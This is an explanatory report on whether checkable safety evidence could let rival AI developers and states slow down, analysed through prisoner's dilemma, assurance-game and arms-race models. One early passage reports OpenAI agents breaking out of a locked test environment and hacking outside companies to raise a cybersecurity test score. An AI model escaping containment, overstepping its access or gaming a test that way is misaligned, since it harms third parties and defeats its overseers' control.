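# Whether checkable safety evidence would let rival AI developers slow down

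## What is being asked, and what could be checked?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster than they would otherwise choose, because each fears what will happen if a rival gets ahead. The main competitors are frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 many people who work for them called for a slower pace, usually on the condition that others slow down as well. Developers can rely on that condition only if they can tell whether the others have met it. The question is whether they would hold back if they had checkable evidence about each other.

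### The rivals and their reasons

The largest frontier developers in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them, offering powerful models that are often cheaper to use, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). No agreement could cover both countries without the governments in Washington and Beijing.

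The American companies say that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and change little else. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety commitment, a promise not to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). A few months later Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to develop their own successors, argued that a pause by one company would put another in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that a pause is meant to allow. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, likewise describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to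 slow down unilaterally.

Politicians in Washington apply the argument to countries. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slower pace but accepts part of this. He wrote that the lead of US companies over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead (reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 6 December he said that the US industry should not pause unless China joined, and he put the chances of that at "very low" but added "but we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

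The Chinese position differs from the American one. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount". That is an objection to slowing down at all, with no condition about what Americans do. The government has been less definite. When a reporter asked on 8 December whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not say yes or no, but called for talks on AI safety at the United Nations and similar bodies, according to *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (张, 2026). The two governments do plan to talk, though. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

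### Alignment, restraint and pacing

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an alignment failure in which its own AI agents broke out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the episode among the events that turned industry insiders towards a slowdown.

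Restraint means developing AI more slowly than one could, whether by slowing slightly or by pausing entirely. Pacing is the 2026 term for a milder form, in which developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An outsider who finds a training run in progress has found a breach of a full pause, but would need to establish how fast the work is going to tell whether it breaches a pacing commitment.

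Checkable evidence is evidence that a rival, or a third party the rival trusts, can verify without taking the developer's word. Unlike a press release about a model's safety, a test qualifies if the rival's own experts can repeat it and confirm that they are testing the right model.

### Four things evidence could show

Suppose two haulage firms deliver fuel to the same town over one old bridge. The first lorry to arrive each morning gets the best price, so both drivers hurry, but if either lorry brings the bridge down, both firms go out of business. The owner of one firm might worry about whether the other firm's lorry has sound brakes, which a mechanic's inspection would settle. The owner might also worry about whether the other firm looks after its fleet, so that next month's lorry will be sound too. Checking that requires maintenance logs and drivers' records. If the firms have agreed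 on a speed limit, the owner will also want to know whether the other driver keeps to it, and can check the tachograph, the device that records a lorry's speed.

None of these papers can replace another. A lorry with perfect brakes can still break the speed limit, a slow one may have brakes that barely work, and a conscientious firm can still send out a faulty vehicle.

Now suppose an engineer surveys the bridge and finds that any loaded lorry crossing at speed might bring it down. The owner now knows that hurrying is a bad idea for his own drivers too, however good their brakes are, although he has learned nothing about the other firm.

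The same four kinds of evidence exist, at least in principle, for AI:

| What the evidence would show | The doubt it bears on |
|---|---|
| A particular model is aligned | Would this system cause a catastrophe? |
| The developer works carefully | Can we expect its next system to be safe? |
| The developer has slowed down | Is it keeping its side of the bargain? |
| The technology is dangerous whoever builds it | Would we be safe if we won the race ourselves? |

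Amodei proposes that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, to check safety practices, verify that the company keeps its commitments and help to assess whether its models are aligned. These are three different findings, though public discussion often conflates them. A team could be well placed to make one but poorly placed to make another. Anthropic's own conditional offer depends on only one of these findings. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, and it does not ask them to prove that their models are aligned.

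People can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it shows a careless developer or a dangerous technology. A rival could take the OpenAI break-out as proof that OpenAI was careless and conclude that a more careful company has nothing to fear. Amodei rejects that reading. He says that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had been its own. The incident could give people a reason to slow down or a reason to beat OpenAI, depending on which reading they accept.

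### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, offers two simple models of the race. In both, developers A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each table cell gives A's result, then B's. Mutual restraint counts as zero, so positive numbers are better than that outcome and negative numbers are worse. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

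In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| A races | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets +1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this game is for both to race, which leaves each with −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

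In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races:

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A races | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Here even a developer that races alone and wins is worse off than under mutual restraint, because the danger of a hurried system outweighs the prize. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, since a developer that abandons it drops from 0 to −1. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a developer that stops alone drops from −2 to −3. In a third equilibrium, each side restrains itself with probability one half, but the slightest change in either side's expectations upsets it. Two developers with these preferences could end up in either of the stable outcomes, depending on what each expects the other to do.

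A's choice in the assurance game depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. Let r be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. A's expected payoff is −3(1 − r) from restraint and −r − 2(1 − r) from racing. At r = 0.2 these are −2.4 and −1.8, so A races. At r = 0.9 they are −0.3 and −1.1, so A holds back. The two payoffs are equal at r = 0.5, so any evidence that raises A's estimate from below 0.5 to above it changes A's decision from racing to restraint.

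The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives −2(1 − r) for restraint and r − (1 − r) for racing. Racing is better by 1 at every value of r. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still race, and would do better than before. Evidence about B's restraint therefore cannot change A's choice through trust alone, but it can still help by making a penalty possible. A fine of 2 on any developer caught racing would lower A's payoff from racing from +1 to −1 if B holds back, and from −1 to −3 if B races. Restraint would then be A's best choice whatever B did. The fine would require somebody able to catch the offender and collect it.

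Developers may also hold back if they face the same choice many times, because each can respond to a rival's racing by racing in the next round. This deterrent depends on there being a next round. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and if that lead proved permanent, the race would be close to a one-round game.

Observers disagree about which game the developers are in. Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. They differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew that its rival had stopped.

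*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a positive number for the intensity of the rivalry. On that definition, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. The formula leaves out catastrophe, however. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one, and much of its conclusion follows from that choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows the costs of the race to exceed the benefits of winning it. It also cites earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argued that the race is a trust dilemma because it raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control.

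A less hopeful possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint and so have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with this structure in each round. Two players earn 2 points each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk over the whole race exceeds about 13%. Gao's "development is paramount" sounds more like deadlock than either of the other games, though one adviser's remark at a conference is weak evidence of what a government wants.

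### Two disputed claims

One claim is that safety assurances that nobody can verify push rivals to race, because a developer that cannot tell a careful competitor from a careless one has to plan for the careless one. The calls for a slower pace in September 2026 did meet with disbelief. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies already in front. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the calls to an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. This disbelief is compatible with the claim but does not establish it, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it fully believed its rivals' assurances.

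The other dispute is whether proof of danger would change developers' incentives more than proof of alignment. Some think it would, because it makes winning less attractive to everyone, while a rival's proof that its model is safe leaves winning just as attractive and may make the race look less risky. Others think proof of danger would matter less, because a developer can accept that the technology is dangerous in general and still think itself the most likely to handle it safely. A developer also can't learn from proof of danger whether its rivals have stopped.

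## Would rivals stop racing if they trusted each other?

Trusting a rival to hold back changes a developer's decision only if the developer would then prefer to hold back too. That preference depends on what the developer could win and how likely the winner's system is to cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, builds a small model from these quantities. Its author, a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ikaxas, wrote it to dispute the common view that developers have to race whatever they believe about each other.

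### How danger changes the game

As in the two earlier games, developers A and B each choose between restraint and racing, and each gets a payoff of zero if both choose restraint. The race here is to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A developer that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system is misaligned with probability p, the catastrophe probability, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise the system works as intended, and the winner gains W while the other side loses L. The essay sets L equal to W, assuming that the winner's gain comes entirely from the loser.

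Suppose that W and L are both 10 and D is 90, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A can then expect the following:

| What happens | A's expected payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | (1 − p)W − pD | +5 | −10 |
| Only B races | −(1 − p)L − pD | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −pD | −4.5 | −18 |

The last row contains only the danger, because an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10 averages out to nothing.

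If B races, A does better by racing too, at either level of danger. If B holds back, A's best choice depends on the danger. At 5%, racing alone is worth +5, so A races whatever B does and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing alone is worth −10, so A does better by holding back too and getting zero, which makes the game an assurance game.

The game changes at the point where racing alone is worth exactly zero, which is where (1 − p)W equals pD. Solving for p gives the crossover:

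p* = W/(W + D)

If D is nine times W, p* is 10%. The essay calls this ratio conservative, since catastrophe would mean humans losing control over the future and probably going extinct. It suggests that D could also plausibly be 99 times W, which would put p* at 1%.

The essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A crossover of 50% requires D to equal W, meaning that the catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. Ash's main fear was that a rival would build the technology in secret, align it and win. That outcome is L, which doesn't appear in the formula for p*, so how much A fears defeat doesn't affect what A would do if it were certain that B had stopped.

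### How much trust is enough

A developer is never certain. The same payoffs also determine how confident A must be in B's restraint. The essay does not calculate this, so the arithmetic that follows extends its argument.

As before, r is the probability that A assigns to B holding back. Setting the danger aside, racing improves A's position by W whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains W instead of nothing. If B races, A replaces a certain loss of W with an even chance of winning or losing W. This gain counts only if the winner's system is aligned, so the expected benefit of racing is (1 − p)W.

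The expected cost depends on B. If B is racing anyway, somebody will build the system and the danger is p with or without A. A adds to the danger only if B would have held back, so racing costs A an expected r × pD. Restraint is therefore A's best choice when r is at least the trust threshold:

r* = (1 − p)W/(pD)

| Catastrophe probability | Trust needed if D = 9W | Trust needed if D = 99W |
|---|---|---|
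| 50% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 12% | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5% | no amount is enough | 0.19 |
| 1% | no amount is enough | 1.00 |

When D is nine times W, a developer that puts the danger at 50% should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. At 12%, it should hold back only if it is at least 81% sure its rival will too. At 5%, the required probability is 2.11, which is impossible, so the developer would race even with perfect evidence that its rival will hold back.

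The essay concludes that, in game-theoretic terms, the company leaders' own beliefs about the risk should make cooperation with China possible. It notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". But the conclusion depends as much on how bad catastrophe would be relative to the prize (the ratio of D to W) as on its probability (p), and nobody has measured that ratio. In the table, a leader who believes the probability is 10% would need complete certainty about every rival if catastrophe were nine times as bad as the prize is good, but only 9% confidence if it were 99 times as bad.

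Fear of defeat also raises the trust needed to hold back. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed at a danger of 20% rises from 0.44 to 0.62. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand better evidence before holding back, although it doesn't move the crossover and so cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why people disagree about the game

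Several years earlier, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts made the case for an assurance game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In her game, a player loses one unit by building AI, and a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, in which case each player loses ten. A lone builder can then expect −1 and the other player −10, while two builders can expect −6 each. Each player does best by copying the other. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. Under them, a player would need to be 80% sure that the other will hold back before doing the same, despite the 50% chance of destruction, because she set the loss from extinction equal to the loss of everything to a rival.

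Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive a similar game differently. They accept, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act mainly to survive, but argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. An advantage that large would probably require very fast progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control. And a system able to dominate other countries would give the few people in charge of it the means to dominate their own, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

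In the model, a state that cares only about survival gains little from victory beyond safety, so W is close to zero, and so is p*. Even a small danger then produces an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They add that verification "could be far from perfect", because a state needs less trust as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing.

Their own example shows that rivals may still need a lot of trust to stop racing. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers as ruinous as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say the United States would build. On those figures, it would have to be more than 90% confident of China's restraint to prefer waiting. Their optimism about imperfect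 verification is therefore justified only if the other dangers, war and concentrated power, make racing much worse than a 10% chance of losing control would.

They also suggest that two states might trust each other simply by showing that they are rational, which seems too hopeful. In an assurance game, racing is rational for a state that expects its rival to race, so each state would also need to know what the other expects.

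A model that counts only a country's lead over its rival gives the opposite answer, because it leaves out catastrophe. This is the same as setting D to zero, which raises p* to 100%. Each side then races regardless of what it believes about the other or how likely misalignment is.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), finds both games, not only the one in its title. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, and the model assumes that exactly one country will build it first. If both countries move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still has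 some chance, x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger.

Suppose that being first is worth 8 more than being second and that x is 0.25. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra (0.5 − 0.25) × 8, or 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. The RAND paper calls this a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game. If x were 0.4, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to (0.5 − 0.4) × 8, or 0.8, and a much smaller danger would outweigh it. The model fits pacing better than a full pause, because a country that slows down can still win.

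*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker result, in which a greater shared danger does not deter the race because it affects each side's options equally and cancels out. The same happens in the payoff table above if A is certain that B will race. A then faces the danger p whether or not it races, so it races for the chance of winning. If B might hold back, the danger no longer cancels out, because A's own decision can create a danger that would otherwise not exist. The paper describes developers that already no longer expect each other to hold back, so it is a poor guide to what they would do if they had reason to trust each other.

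If these authors adopted each other's estimates, they would mostly reach each other's conclusions. They disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat, how much winning is worth, and whether a rival might realistically hold back.

The fact that developers are racing doesn't settle the matter either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Their hurry doesn't show that hurrying is in anyone's interest. Mutual racing is also one of the two stable outcomes of an assurance game, so we would expect distrustful developers to behave as they have in 2026 in either game.

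### Where the simple model could mislead

The essay assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so that only the winner's system matters. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, every additional racer would add to the danger. If both systems are used and each has an independent 20% chance of disaster, the combined chance is 36%. With the payoffs used earlier, A would then get −32.4 by racing against B and −26 by letting B race alone, so A should hold back even if it doesn't trust B. With D at nine times W, this holds whenever p exceeds about 11%. Ikaxas accepts the point in reply to a reader and calls the result a harmony game. Grace made a related point in Time in 2023, comparing developers to a crowd on thin ice, where one person sprinting for the riches on the far shore may drop everyone into the water.

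There may also be no decisive winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes the sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Katzke and Futerman say that other states could keep up if AI improved military power only gradually. Winning and losing would then both matter less, which would lower the crossover if catastrophe stayed as bad as before. But W and D might shrink together, because a system too weak to overwhelm a rival's armed forces would also do less harm if its developer lost control of it.

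A more problematic assumption is that a lone developer runs the same risk as the winner of a race. The usual argument for slowing down is that haste makes systems less safe. Suppose the danger is 20% if both race but only 5% if one developer builds alone and can take its time. With the earlier payoffs, A gets +5 if it races alone, −14 if B races alone, and −18 if both race. This is the game of chicken, in which each side most wants the other to give way. Trust now encourages racing, because A will race once it is more than 44% sure that B won't. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic within their own model, but in that model one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, which they list as a limitation.

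Assuming an even chance of winning has no effect on p*, as the essay points out, but it does affect the trust thresholds. If A would win a race 80% of the time and the danger is 20%, A's threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.56, while B's falls to 0.24 because B has little to gain from a race it would probably lose. At a danger of 5%, A would prefer a race to mutual restraint, which makes the game a deadlock for A but not for B.

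This model implies that the weaker side should be easier to persuade. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, volunteers who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to persist with it after a round in which both sides had been unsafe. The experiment does not test this model directly, because each player risked only their own position, not a shared disaster. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people who have fallen behind will calmly work out that catching up isn't worth it.

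Developers may also disagree about the danger, and a single optimist can keep both racing. If A puts p at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will race however much it trusts A. Once A knows this, A will race too, because by its own estimate it gets −18 by racing and −26 by holding back. The RAND model leaves this problem out by using a shared estimate, and Abraham and colleagues say that differing perceptions could change the countries' choices.

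Finally, the people who decide may not weigh catastrophe as heavily as D = 9W implies. In her Time article, Grace observed that most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a firm's reasons for racing into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. A company that counted only its own ruin might think catastrophe about as bad as winning is good, which would raise p* to 50%. One reader of the LessWrong essay added that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing may believe a long delay would mean their own death. Ikaxas replied that most government leaders don't think this way but that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, mutual restraint is worth less to them than the zero the model gives it.

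### If developers can change their minds

Real developers can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can choose any speed at any moment, from a pause to a full race. A safety threshold, set by, for example, the state of alignment research, rises steadily in the background. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the most capable system is above the threshold.

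In a simplified case, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race at full speed, and that the safety threshold rises half as fast as the firms could go. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year without danger. If both race for ever, their profits grow 5 percentage points faster, but they accept the risk of disaster. If that risk is constant and above 5% a year, keeping pace is worth more to both firms than racing each other.

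Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, firms whose choices depend only on the current state of the race cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. In the one-off model, racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a developer that holds back while its rival races loses everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can stop at a point it considers dangerous enough and wait for its rival or the safety threshold to catch up, which gives up some of its lead but keeps it in the race.

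These firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so the result does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

The RAND report also has a version in which countries choose repeatedly between caution and haste until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when mutual caution benefits both countries more in the meantime than mutual haste. If both countries came to believe that AGI was close, they would give less weight to the future rewards of cooperation at the time when the danger was most immediate.

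### What changes with more than two rivals

The calculations so far have involved two sides. Suppose instead that a developer has five rivals and believes each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure that all five will hold back, the developer would have to be about 98% sure of each one.

In the essay's model, with D at nine times W, a developer with a single rival that it trusts at 90% should hold back if p, the level of danger, is above 11%. If the model is extended to six developers with equal chances, so that each has five such rivals, p has to be above about 15%. Developers that trusted each other well enough in pairs might therefore still race as a group.

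The 59% figure assumes that each rival decides independently. If all five answered to the same regulator, or had each promised to stop only if the others did, they would tend to hold back or race together, and the chance that all five hold back could be much closer to 90%. It could not be higher than 90%, because it cannot exceed the chance that the least reliable rival holds back.

Firms may also be less willing to hold back when they have more rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's own chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

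Their model also has a critical market size, above which the firms race even though they know that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, the expected value is positive. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes it, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The shared danger cancelled out between two developers for the same reason.

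Mergers between firms would reduce the pressure to race, and a cautious government-run project might too. Cutting the industry's resources can backfire. Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also lower the chance of doom, because they can spend more on safety.

Trust also helps somewhat in the model, because firms can slow down by degrees. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors' best response is to slow down somewhat too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm's restraint can therefore do some good even if the firm isn't sure of all five rivals, as long as they believe it will hold back.

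## How can doubt alone cause a race?

Two developers in an assurance game can race even though both would rather hold back, because neither trusts the other to do so. Political scientists and economists studied this problem in arms races long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, but each has reasons to doubt the rest. Another hunter might not understand the plan, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might himself distrust a third hunter. A hunter who voices his doubt makes cooperation harder, because the others then expect him to leave.

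States also face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. A developer that buys more computing power only to avoid falling behind puts its rivals in Germany's position, because they can see the computing power but not the reason for buying it.

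People under this pressure may not even consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis thought the security dilemma is driven most by how much harm a state would suffer if it were exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait to see whether a continental power was aggressive. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time it found out. Likewise, a developer that could catch up within weeks of discovering a rival's secret project can more safely trust its rivals than one that would never catch up.

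*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Both games do leave out anything that might enforce an agreement. They are more useful for testing whether distrust could cause a race between rivals who are neither greedy nor stupid.

### How a small doubt spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that doubt alone can cause a race. In their model, two states each decide once whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get zero. A state that holds back while the other builds loses d. A state that builds loses c, but gains a small bonus μ if it is the only one to build. Each state knows its own c but not its rival's. If the states are AI developers, c stands for everything that makes a developer reluctant to race, including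 its fear of causing a catastrophe.

A developer whose c is smaller than μ will race whatever its rival does. Every other developer would rather hold back if it were sure its rival would too. But if it thinks its rival will race with probability q, racing is its best choice when c is below (1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) Only 5% of possible developers have a cost below 0.4 and so would always race. But a developer that sees a 5% chance of facing one of them should race if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88. That is true of 11% of developers, so the chance that a rival races is really 11%, and the calculation starts again:

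| Chance that the rival races | Racing is best if one's own cost is below | Share of developers that race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 11% |
| 11% | 1.46 | 18% |
| 18% | 2.15 | 27% |
| 27% | 2.98 | 37% |
| 37% | 3.97 | 50% |
| 50% | 5.17 | 65% |
| 65% | 6.60 | 82% |
| 82% | 8.32 | 100% |

The table shows steps in each developer's reasoning, so both could go through all of them before either acts. Racing is the only equilibrium, even though 95% of developers would have preferred mutual restraint.

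The outcome depends less on the number of aggressive developers than on whether there are enough slightly less aggressive ones whose racing would give others a reason to race. Suppose that 5% of developers still have costs below 0.4 but the other 95% have costs between 4 and 8. The first step again gives anyone with a cost below 0.88 a reason to race, but nobody has a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, so the chain stops. The 95% can then hold back in equilibrium, although everyone racing is still an equilibrium too. Baliga and Sjöström's general condition for the chain to run to the end is that, for every cost c, the chance that a rival's cost is c or less, multiplied by d, is at least c.

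Baliga and Sjöström add that the chain cannot start if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, each knows that the other knows, and so on. In the example, suppose it is common knowledge that A's cost is 3. A then worries only about the 5% chance that B is the type that always races, which is too small to make A race. B can work this out, so it also holds back unless it is that type. Preventing a race between two developers might therefore require only one of them to be transparent. But B has to learn how reluctant A is to race, which a safety test of A's latest model would not show.

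### Would a promise help?

Promises of restraint between the developers may carry no information if nobody can check them and making them doesn't lower a developer's payoff. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk, and Robert Aumann made this argument about them in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the assurance game set out at the start, a developer that intends to race gets −1 if its rival holds back and −2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, as a sincere developer does, and would make the same promise.

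Baliga and Sjöström found that communication can prevent some races caused by doubt. In their model, developers also want to avoid a mismatch, where one races and the other holds back. Those who are neither very aggressive nor very reluctant to race want this most. Before acting, each developer announces "Dove" or "Hawk". The most reluctant developers say Dove sincerely, and the most aggressive say it to make their rivals less wary. Those in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, both hold back. If only one says Hawk, both race. If both say Dove, the reluctant developers hold back and the aggressive ones race.

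The talk works because it removes the middling developers from the group that says Dove. That leaves a gap in the range of costs, which stops the chain of fear. With the numbers used above, 19% of developers are aggressive, 17% are middling and 64% are reluctant. Two developers drawn at random both hold back 44% of the time and both race 32% of the time. Without talk, they would always race. In the other 24% of cases, an aggressive developer races while a reluctant one, having believed it, holds back. If μ were 0.01, so that only one developer in 800 always preferred to race, the chance that both race would fall to 4%.

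Baliga and Sjöström compare the insincere doves to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it. Their result proves that Aumann's argument doesn't cover every case, but it is hard to imagine two AI companies each announcing that they will race and then deciding not to because the other said the same. The model also has equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages.

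Talk is even less useful when the doubt is about the facts rather than the rival's wishes. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two countries that each get a slightly inaccurate private reading of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. They compare this to the period before the First World War, when states were unsure how much the weapons of the day favoured the attacker. Before the Second World War, by contrast, the doubt was about what Germany wanted.

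AI developers could face the same problem in estimating how dangerous their technology is. In the model from the previous section, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the danger below 10% races no matter what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two developers' estimates are never more than two percentage points apart. A developer that puts the danger at 13% knows that its rival's estimate is at least 11%, so it knows both prefer mutual restraint. But a rival at 11% would have to consider that the first developer might be at 9% and race. The developer at 13% may therefore expect its rival to race as a precaution, and may race itself. A developer at 15% then has reason to worry that its rival is at 13% and may race too.

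Acharya and Ramsay found that, under their assumptions, no reading is reassuring enough to stop this, so both countries always arm. Letting one country send messages from any finite list does not help. Letting both choose between two messages does not help either if a country gains little by matching the other's restraint. They leave open whether richer conversations would help.

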